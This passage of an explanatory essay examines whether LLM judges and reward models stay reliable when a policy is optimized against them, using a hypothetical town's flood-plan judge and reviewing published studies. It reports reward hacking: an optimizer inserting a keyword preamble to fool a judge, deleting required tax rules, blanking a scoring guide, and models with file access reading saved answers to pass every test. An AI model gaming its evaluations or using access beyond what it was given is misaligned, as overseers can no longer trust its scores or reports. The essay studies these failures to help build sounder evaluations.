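Most of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Correlations recomputed from the published scores of the other six judges are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. Six judges are too few to show that the remaining difference is real, and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 span less than 4 points, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. But testers need to catch judges like RRM-32B, and they would not have caught this one from its accuracy on three benchmarks.

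Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons for the fidelity score and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so a judge may score well partly because its reasoning resembles Gemini's. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's decisions against those of human annotators. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict. For the plan judge, the panel could write down why it preferred each plan, and the tester could check whether the judge gives the same reasons.

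### Separating robustness from accuracy

None of these three studies measured robustness to natural shift separately from accuracy and compared it with robustness to search. A link is plausible because the same fault can cause errors under both. A judge that relies on bullet points will make mistakes when a good answer has none, and a policy can exploit that reliance by adding bullet points to any answer. But a natural test can only find cues that vary in ordinary text. It would never reveal that a judge gives high scores to strings like the optimized gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers, because nobody writes them.

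To test for the link, a researcher would have to remove the effect of general accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did for images. Let N be a judge's accuracy under natural shift, S its outcome under search and A its ordinary accuracy. The partial correlation between N and S, which measures their link at a given level of A, is

$$r_{NS\cdot A} = \frac{r_{NS}-r_{NA}\,r_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NA}^2)(1-r_{SA}^2)}}.$$

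Suppose $r_{SA}$ is 0.87, as in the best-of-16 experiment, and $r_{NA}$ is 0.9. Then N and S would have a correlation of 0.78 even if general accuracy were the only link between them. If the observed correlation were 0.85, the partial correlation controlling for A would be only about 0.31.

Detecting a partial correlation of 0.31 with 80% probability takes about 80 judges, assuming they are independent. The 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested would be enough, and their best-of-16 results already exist, so a researcher would only need to add tests with rewordings, new formats and other languages. With the 17 judges they used for reinforcement learning, a researcher could reliably detect only a partial correlation above about 0.65.

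### Training judges to ignore rewording

To find out whether making a judge more robust to natural shift would also make it more robust to search, someone has to change the judge and run the search again. A correlation between the two kinds of robustness can't show this.

Wu and colleagues did this with paraphrases. They trained a reward model on responses with known quality scores and had a language model paraphrase each response. For a prompt x, a response y with quality score s, and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimized the average of

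$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate scores, and the right-hand term penalizes differences in score between a response and its paraphrase. A judge that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty, so the accuracy term is needed to prevent that. The paper sets α to 10.

The resulting judge lost less accuracy under all the changes in reWordBench, including those that don't resemble paraphrases. It was also less accurate on unaltered items.

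| Category | Original accuracy, standard training | Original accuracy, paraphrase training | Accuracy after changes, standard | Accuracy after changes, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in chat accuracy shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Of this 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from better accuracy on altered items and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. On safety prompts, the new judge was less accurate on both the original and altered versions, but its drop was smaller, so reporting only the drops would have made it look like an improvement.

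Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples reduced the drops by less, so the penalty for inconsistent scores did some of the work.

Wu and colleagues then used each judge for best-of-64 selection, and also fine-tuned a policy on the answers each judge selected. When another language model compared the results, it chose those from the paraphrase-trained judge more often in every setting, up to 59% of the time. This judge was less accurate on the original benchmark, so higher accuracy there can't explain its advantage. This is some of the best evidence that training for natural robustness can also help under search.

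This result has two limitations. The model that compared the outputs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases used in training, so it may have favored outputs chosen by a judge trained on its style. Controlling for length, a common bias in such comparisons, didn't change the overall result. The search was also moderate, at about 3.2 nats, and Wu and colleagues report only one value of n, so better outputs at n = 64 don't show that quality keeps rising for longer as n increases. To test that, the town would have to compare the two judges at several values of n or train a planner against each.

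### Training judges to notice differences

A judge can also fail by treating different things alike. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, call a reward model consistent if it can match similar questions to their correct answers. Given the question "What does ROM stand for in computing?", it should score "Read-Only Memory" above "Random Access Memory", which correctly answers a very similar question. This comparison resembles the reversed-content control in a flip test.

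Standard reward models chose the right answer 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, while people chose it 82.8% of the time. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one reward model on pairs of this kind from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train one policy against it and another against a standard reward model. People rated answers to 500 questions.

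| Rating by people | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in a direct comparison | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| Acceptable | 44% | 52% |
| Unacceptable | 26% | 28% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The more consistent judge led to more useful answers, though not noticeably more accurate ones. The share that people rejected rose slightly, because they were unsure about fewer answers. With 500 questions, the difference in preferences is unlikely to be due to chance. But there was only one policy for each judge, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

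Fine-tuning made the judge much more consistent but barely changed its ordinary accuracy on the preference datasets, so standard accuracy tests would not have shown the improvement. Consistency might therefore predict a judge's usefulness in training better than ordinary accuracy does, although two judges are too few to establish that.

The experiment doesn't show that the better judge would withstand more search, because Shen and colleagues compared the finished policies but didn't measure how quality changed as training continued. If the standard judge gave worse guidance from the start, it would produce a worse policy even without being exploited.

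### Training on failures that a search found

Bukharin and colleagues tried the opposite approach, training reward models on overrated answers their attacker had found. They paired each one with an ordinary answer that the judge scored above average, and labeled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrained the judge from scratch. Then they attacked the new judge, added its failures to the data and retrained again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

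Policies trained against the new judge stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many training steps as with standard training. In the synthetic experiments, however, the policy's peak quality rose only a little, and most of the benefit was that quality fell less afterwards. A town would therefore benefit most if it can't tell when to stop training, and less if its panel can check the planner often enough to stop at the peak.

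Ordinary accuracy held up.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Training on found failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

These figures also give a little evidence about natural shift. The judges were trained on HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations that, according to Wu and colleagues, doesn't explicitly cover safety, coding or arithmetic. Accuracy in these new domains stayed about the same after training against attacks, with no obvious loss of the kind found in image classifiers, but the judges weren't tested on rewordings or changed formats. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each judge to keep, so the benchmark wasn't an independent check.

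Policies did best with about 1,000 attack examples and worse with more, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar. The whole procedure, including the attacks, took about 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Even after two rounds, another kind of search might succeed.

Another method in the same comparison used no attacker. It added training pairs in which one response was written for a different, randomly chosen prompt, which taught the judge to prefer answers that fit the question. This counts as training on natural inputs by the criterion of influence. Bukharin and colleagues call it "quite a strong baseline", although training on the attacker's answers kept the policy stable for longer.

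Bukharin and colleagues tried these random responses as attacks in their synthetic experiments, and none fooled the judge. Training on examples can apparently make a judge safer to optimize against even if it already scores them correctly. The pairs resemble those of Shen and colleagues, who used the answer to a similar question instead of a random answer. Both methods train the judge on how well an answer fits its prompt, and both led to better policies or more stable training. For the plan judge, the town could add training pairs that match a brief for one stretch of river with a good plan for another.

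### Judges that agree until the search begins

Two judges can agree on almost every ordinary item and still disagree strongly on what a policy writes. In the synthetic experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, the attacker tried to drive apart the scores of two reward models that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. The attacker found strong disagreements for nearly every prompt, so the training data alone evidently don't determine how a judge scores unusual answers.

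This is why researchers have tried ensembles, which combine several reward models. One can train the policy on their average score, or first subtract a multiple of the standard deviation so that disagreement lowers the reward. If two models score a plan 8 and 2, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves a reward of 2. If both models score the plan 5, the reward stays at 5.

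Averaging judges' scores, like taking the majority vote of Kohli's nine judges, can only remove errors the judges don't share. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared and half specific to that judge. The average of five judges then has an error variance of 0.6, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5. If true quality also has a variance of 1 and all errors are normally distributed noise, best-of-n selection with one judge achieves 71% of the possible gain, compared with 79% for five judges and 82% for an unlimited number. Where errors aren't simple noise, a hard search can do more damage because it can concentrate on a fault every judge has.

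Bukharin and colleagues summarize earlier work, including a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking (raising the judge's score by exploiting its faults) but don't prevent it. In their own synthetic experiments, a single judge trained on failures already found did at least as well as ensembles that used the average score or the average minus the standard deviation. They also argue against penalizing disagreement throughout training, because on ordinary answers the penalty may just add noise.

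### Searching in another language

None of the experiments above optimized a policy in one language against a judge trained in another. Testing the judge on natural text in the new language is not enough to predict what would happen, because the test result combines errors that have different effects when a policy is optimized against the judge.

A judge that marks every Portuguese plan down by the same amount does no harm if the planner must answer each Portuguese brief in Portuguese. Best-of-n still picks the same plan. Training with a KL penalty also has the same optimal planner, because subtracting a constant from every score for a brief doesn't change the plans' relative probabilities.

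If the judge instead becomes noisier in Portuguese, the search will gain less. Under the simple noise model, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% reduces the gain from best-of-n from 81% to 59% of what is possible. The judge may also overrate Portuguese phrases that have no English equivalent, which an English search would never find. Since Farid and colleagues found that models agreed far less with local judgments in Hindi than in English, the town can't assume that a judge is equally safe to optimize against in every language.

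To measure the difference, the town could run the same search on matched English and Portuguese briefs, with the output language fixed, and have bilingual panel members read the winning outputs. It should record where approval stops rising in each language, then repeat the search with the planner free to choose the output language.

### The experiments compared

| Study | What varied between judges | Search | Result |
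|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on a fixed set, with some prompts reworded | Best-of-n; reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | Higher accuracy, better outcome; weaker link for reinforcement learning, especially with reworded test prompts |
| Malik and colleagues | Accuracy on new prompts in six domains | Best-of-16; reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Strong link for best-of-16; little difference among decent judges in training, but a large drop when judge and policy were mismatched |
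| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on fixed sets, and whether the judge's reasons matched | Reinforcement learning | Similar accuracy, opposite outcomes; matching reasons predicted better policies |
| Wu and colleagues | Training for equal scores on paraphrases | Best-of-64; fine-tuning on the selected answers | Better outputs, despite lower accuracy on unaltered items |
| Shen and colleagues | Training to tell similar questions apart | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | More useful answers, with ordinary accuracy almost unchanged |
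| Bukharin and colleagues | Training on failures found by an attacker | Reinforcement learning; repeated attacks | Two to three times as many useful training steps, with ordinary accuracy maintained; robustness to rewording not tested |

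## How much search a judge must withstand in use

A town that uses the plan judge's scores only for an annual report on its proposals needs a much less robust judge than a town that trains a planner against them. Adam Gleave's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers cases where one AI system supervises another, and rates each by how easily the supervised system could exploit the supervisor and how much it would gain. Training against a learned reward model gets a high risk rating because it directly rewards a higher score. Auditing tools get a low to medium rating. Gleave calls these ratings subjective, but the two factors are a sensible way to sort the uses of a judge.

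### Five uses and the result that would justify each

| Use | With the plan judge | Pressure on the judge | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring finished work | Reporting the average quality of last year's proposals | None, if nobody selects or rewrites plans by score | Good agreement with the panel on the domains, languages and framings that occur |
| Picking among a few candidates | Keeping the best of 16 drafts | Light selection | The panel approves of the winners at n = 16, and approval hasn't fallen by n = 64 |
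| Automatic prompt improvement | A program rewrites the planner's instructions and keeps the version that scores best | A few attempts, each guided by earlier failures | On new briefs, the panel prefers plans from the new instructions without knowing which are which |
| Long training run | Thousands of updates to the planner | Heavy, and growing with each update | In a trial with the same settings, approval holds up well past the planned length |
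| Choosing among unfamiliar outcomes | A strong optimizer looks for the best way to run the region's water for 50 years | As much as the optimizer can supply | No existing test is enough |

For best-of-16, the panel saves time by reading winners instead of random drafts. About 60 clean winners give the same guarantee of an error rate below 5% as the 960 clean random drafts calculated earlier. The planner still has to write 960 drafts, 16 for each of 60 briefs.

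Scoring finished work can turn into a search without anyone deciding to run one. If 200 people submit proposals and the town funds the top scorer, it is running a best-of-200 search. If applicants see their scores and can resubmit, they will also start writing for the judge. Gleave describes a similar effect in AI development, when developers use an evaluation tool to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. Suppose the town tries 30 versions of the planner and keeps the one with the highest average score. Averaging over many plans removes the judge's random errors but not a consistent preference for, say, plans that cite hydrology reports, so the town may end up keeping the version that cites the most.

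### Prompt improvement as an accidental attack

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt improvement in production, mostly for reviewing contracts. One language model did the task, an LLM judge graded many of the results, and another model rewrote the instructions to raise the score, although nobody set out to attack the judge.

In one compliance task, the judge compared the model's reason for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at finding bad clauses.

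Some of that rise may have corrected unfair failures, since Wahi also describes a judge of this kind rejecting a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The two percentages also can't come from the same number of explanations unless they pool several test sets, because each compliance set seems to have at most 19 cases and no number up to 19 gives both figures. The exploit is still clear enough, because once every explanation contains the preamble, a pass is little evidence that the explanation is good.

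The search was also short, at roughly five rounds per run, but that count understates the pressure on the judge. The optimizer based each edit on a diagnosis of the failed cases, and one edit to the instructions changes every later output. By comparison, drawing five prompts at random and keeping the best would give a KL of only 0.8 nats.

Other runs exploited faults outside the judge:

- A software bug had labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimizer deleted the tax rules from the instructions to agree with the label.
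- In an early prototype that tuned a judge of code quality, the optimizer replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, the software filled in a score of 3 each time, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.
- Models with access to files found saved answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test. Without that access, they passed 68.1%.

Before running such a loop, the town should therefore check its labels and the software that records the scores, as well as the judge. Wahi recommends planting a case that no system can pass legitimately, so that a perfect score reveals leaked answers, though this wouldn't have caught the preamble.

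Held-out cases might not catch it either. They can show that the optimizer memorized examples, but if it learned a phrase that the judge overrates, the score will rise on both the cases it saw and the held-out ones. On the largest test set, Wahi let the optimizer see 81 cases and held back 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 and by 10.5 points on the 19, which he takes as good evidence that the improvement generalized. But a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more passes, and an LLM judge graded both groups.

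The panel has to compare plans written under the old and new instructions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 70%, it needs to read about 90 plans from each version. That is a reasonable amount of work for a change that affects every plan the town receives afterwards.

Rewording the judge's instructions may not fix it. Wahi tried this in four rounds with the judge of code quality, and its agreement with the reference scores never rose above the starting level. This fits with Liu and colleagues' finding that warning a judge about a specific trick didn't stop the trick from working. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This is weak evidence for the new order, because the gain is five repositories out of 54 (three compared with the original instructions), and a model had supplied 39 of the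 54 reference scores.

### The case that a judge needs only local accuracy

One objection to Gleave's concern is that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a judge that withstands every attack. The judge only has to rank outputs the current policy is likely to produce. When the policy changes, people label its new outputs and the developers retrain the judge. A judge with many faults needs more labels, but it can still lead to a good policy. The town will use the planner, not the judge, so a fault in the judge that never affects the planner does no harm.

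The KL bound from the earlier section shows how much retesting the planner at each stage can help. Suppose the panel reads 3,000 drafts from the current planner and finds no errors, and the next stage of training moves the planner by 0.1 nats. Errors can then make up at most about 4% of its drafts. If the town repeats this for ten stages, scores follow a bell curve, and training keeps pushing in the same direction, the planner ends up 10 nats from where it started, and the panel has read 30,000 drafts. The panel would have to read more than $10^{110}$ drafts to guarantee the same 4% at 10 nats with a single test of the original planner.

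Fewer labels may be enough. With 300 clean drafts per stage, the bound rises only to about 8%, and the panel reads 3,000 drafts in all.

A KL penalty also slows the planner's changes, which gives the panel time to read. The optimized gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers would be easy to filter out, because an ordinary planner would almost never write it. Such a crude exploit makes the product worse, so developers have a commercial reason to notice and fix it early.

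A more radical proposal is to avoid building systems that aim for a high score from a judge. If a planner's goal is the score, a plan that fools the judge serves that goal as well as a good plan does. An engineer who wants the town to stay dry has no reason to look for plans that would trick her into thinking it will, and she would try to avoid them because they wouldn't keep the town dry. An AI that cared about the town in the same way would use its own judgment to guide its search and wouldn't search for errors in that judgment. Its values could then be imperfect without its own planning subjecting them to a worst-case attack.

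This is a good objection to one design, but it leaves open how developers would give the AI those values. If they train it with a judge's scores, the judge's faults could shape its values. Having the AI consider only two or three plans doesn't settle the matter either, because the process that produced them may already have involved heavy selection. The tester would have to check the AI's values instead of the judge's scores, which may be no easier.

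### Why local accuracy may not be enough

Gleave doubts that more capable systems will become robust on their own, and his main example is the game of Go. His team trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. KataGo would pass almost any test against ordinary human players, and developers build such programs to withstand opponents, so one would expect them to be unusually hard to exploit. The result dates from 2022, and playing Go is very different from judging flood plans, but it shows that a system can perform excellently on ordinary inputs and still have a serious weakness that a modest search can find.

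A filter for gibberish would not have stopped the preamble in Wahi's contract reviews, the refusals with invented rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b, or the single opening sentence that received a perfect score from a process reward model, because all three were readable text. A filter could check for each of these only after somebody had found it. A filter that only rejects improbable text may do little against readable exploits, because a trained policy can reach them through small changes to ordinary writing.

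Fresh labels help only if they arrive in time. Gleave warns that a system may exploit its reward model faster than people can correct it. If the panel reads 300 plans a week, the schedule with 3,000 drafts per stage takes nearly two years, while the one with 300 takes ten weeks. A training run could easily cover the same distance in days, so the town would have to stop it after each stage and wait for new labels. Developers in a hurry will be tempted to skip some of these pauses.

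The number of labels also depends on how well corrections generalize. A few rounds may be enough if correcting one overrated plan teaches the judge to reject similar plans, but if every exploit needs its own correction, the panel may never correct them all. The evidence is mixed. Two rounds of correction stopped the attack that Bukharin and colleagues developed, but a different attack might still work.

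Before anyone notices an exploit, training may have rewarded the planner for it many times. Correcting the judge might remove the habit, or it might teach the planner to exploit the judge in a less obvious way. The town can reduce this risk by restoring the planner's last checkpoint from before the exploit and retraining from there with the corrected judge. This takes more labels and computing power, but the planner doesn't keep what it learned from the bad scores.

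None of this helps when people can't tell whether an outcome is good. Fresh labels then train the judge to repeat people's mistakes, and the local test will show no problem.

### Do good moral answers survive optimization?

A 2023 debate concerned how much we can learn from a model's sensible moral judgments. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger somewhat more optimistic about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. All three were researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

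Barnett's claim was about having an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them. A system might understand what people value and still lie about it or stay silent, but GPT-4 answers when someone asks whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected later models that also handle images to provide an adequate "human value function", and said he might bet against anyone who disagreed. The plan judge is a small version of this function.

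Barnett's examples of the older worry include a talk by Soares and an essay by Yudkowsky. In the talk, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the instruction leaves out other things he cares about. In the essay, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, without saying that she should be alive and unhurt. Barnett gives good evidence that an LLM judge would mark down both outcomes without needing a list of everything people value.

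He also rejects the reply that a judge must be morally wiser than people. Yudkowsky's essay describes the missing information as judgments a person would already make. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky defined the difficulty of alignment in terms of a modest aim, an AI that doesn't kill everyone. An average person's judgment might be enough for that aim.

Part of the reply from MIRI's side is that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen goal, and much less of it is choosing the goal. Barnett quotes Soares as having long said this. Even with a perfect judge, the AI might not pursue what the judge approves of.

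Critics of the post also objected that a judge's ability to answer questions people can easily judge doesn't show that its answers are safe to optimize for. A powerful optimizer will look for whatever gets approval, including outcomes that only look good. People can already get human-level moral answers by phoning a stranger, and nobody would expect that to make a powerful optimizer safe.

In the discussion that followed, Barnett accepted that a human-level description of our values might have strange faults under extreme optimization. He treated this as a further problem that large numbers of well-aligned, human-level AIs might help solve. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much progress GPT-4's judgments represent if they would fail under a strong search than about whether they would fail.

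Barnett's original post already distinguishes two difficulties that people had foreseen in specifying values. The first is the complexity of human values, and the second is edge instantiation, in which the highest-scoring outcome is an extreme one that nobody had in mind. GPT-4's answers to everyday questions are evidence that a model can learn complex values from text. They provide little evidence about edge instantiation, because people rarely ask about the outcomes that an optimizer would find.

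A year later, Barnett stood by the post but said he had worded it carelessly. He restated his point as a claim about behavior, that language models usually do what their users mean and don't take instructions to a literal extreme. This is evidence about how those models act in ordinary use, but not about what would happen if another system searched for outcomes they approve of. Later results give some reason for caution, because judges with almost equal accuracy on ordinary answers have produced one policy that improved and another that collapsed.

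### The plan judge at low and high pressure

Suppose the planner writes 16 drafts for each stretch of river, the judge picks one, and the panel and an engineer read it before anyone builds anything. Both cases allow this use. Someone who thinks local accuracy is enough will point out that the drafts come from the same planner as the test items. Someone who worries about worst-case failures will accept that 16 drafts are very unlikely to include the rare text that breaks the judge. Barnett's argument also applies, because the town needs sensible judgments about ordinary plans. If the judge makes a mistake, the panel rejects the plan and the town asks for another.

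The two sides disagree once the town trains the planner for several months, but the town can collect evidence on who is right. After each correction, it can record how far the planner moves, in nats, before the panel finds the next exploit. If that distance grows, the corrections are generalizing and the panel is probably keeping up. If it stays the same or shrinks, the town should stop training early and go back to choosing among drafts.

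At the highest pressure, a strong optimizer searches for the best way to run the region's water for 50 years, and its highest-scoring plan hands control of the flood gates to an automated system. The conditions behind the case for local accuracy no longer hold. The plan is unlike anything in the test, no KL limit keeps the optimizer near familiar plans, and the panel can't reliably label an outcome that nobody has lived with. A judge that gives wise answers about ordinary sea walls might still be wrong about this plan.

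Defenders of local accuracy could reply that the town should take smaller steps. It could let the system run one gate for one season, ask residents what they think of the result, and retrain the judge before going further. People who want a more robust judge would probably support the trial but trust a good result less. A system that works well for a season may still fail in a flood that comes once in 30 years, and the trial can correct the judge only if its mistakes appear while the council can still take back control of the gates.
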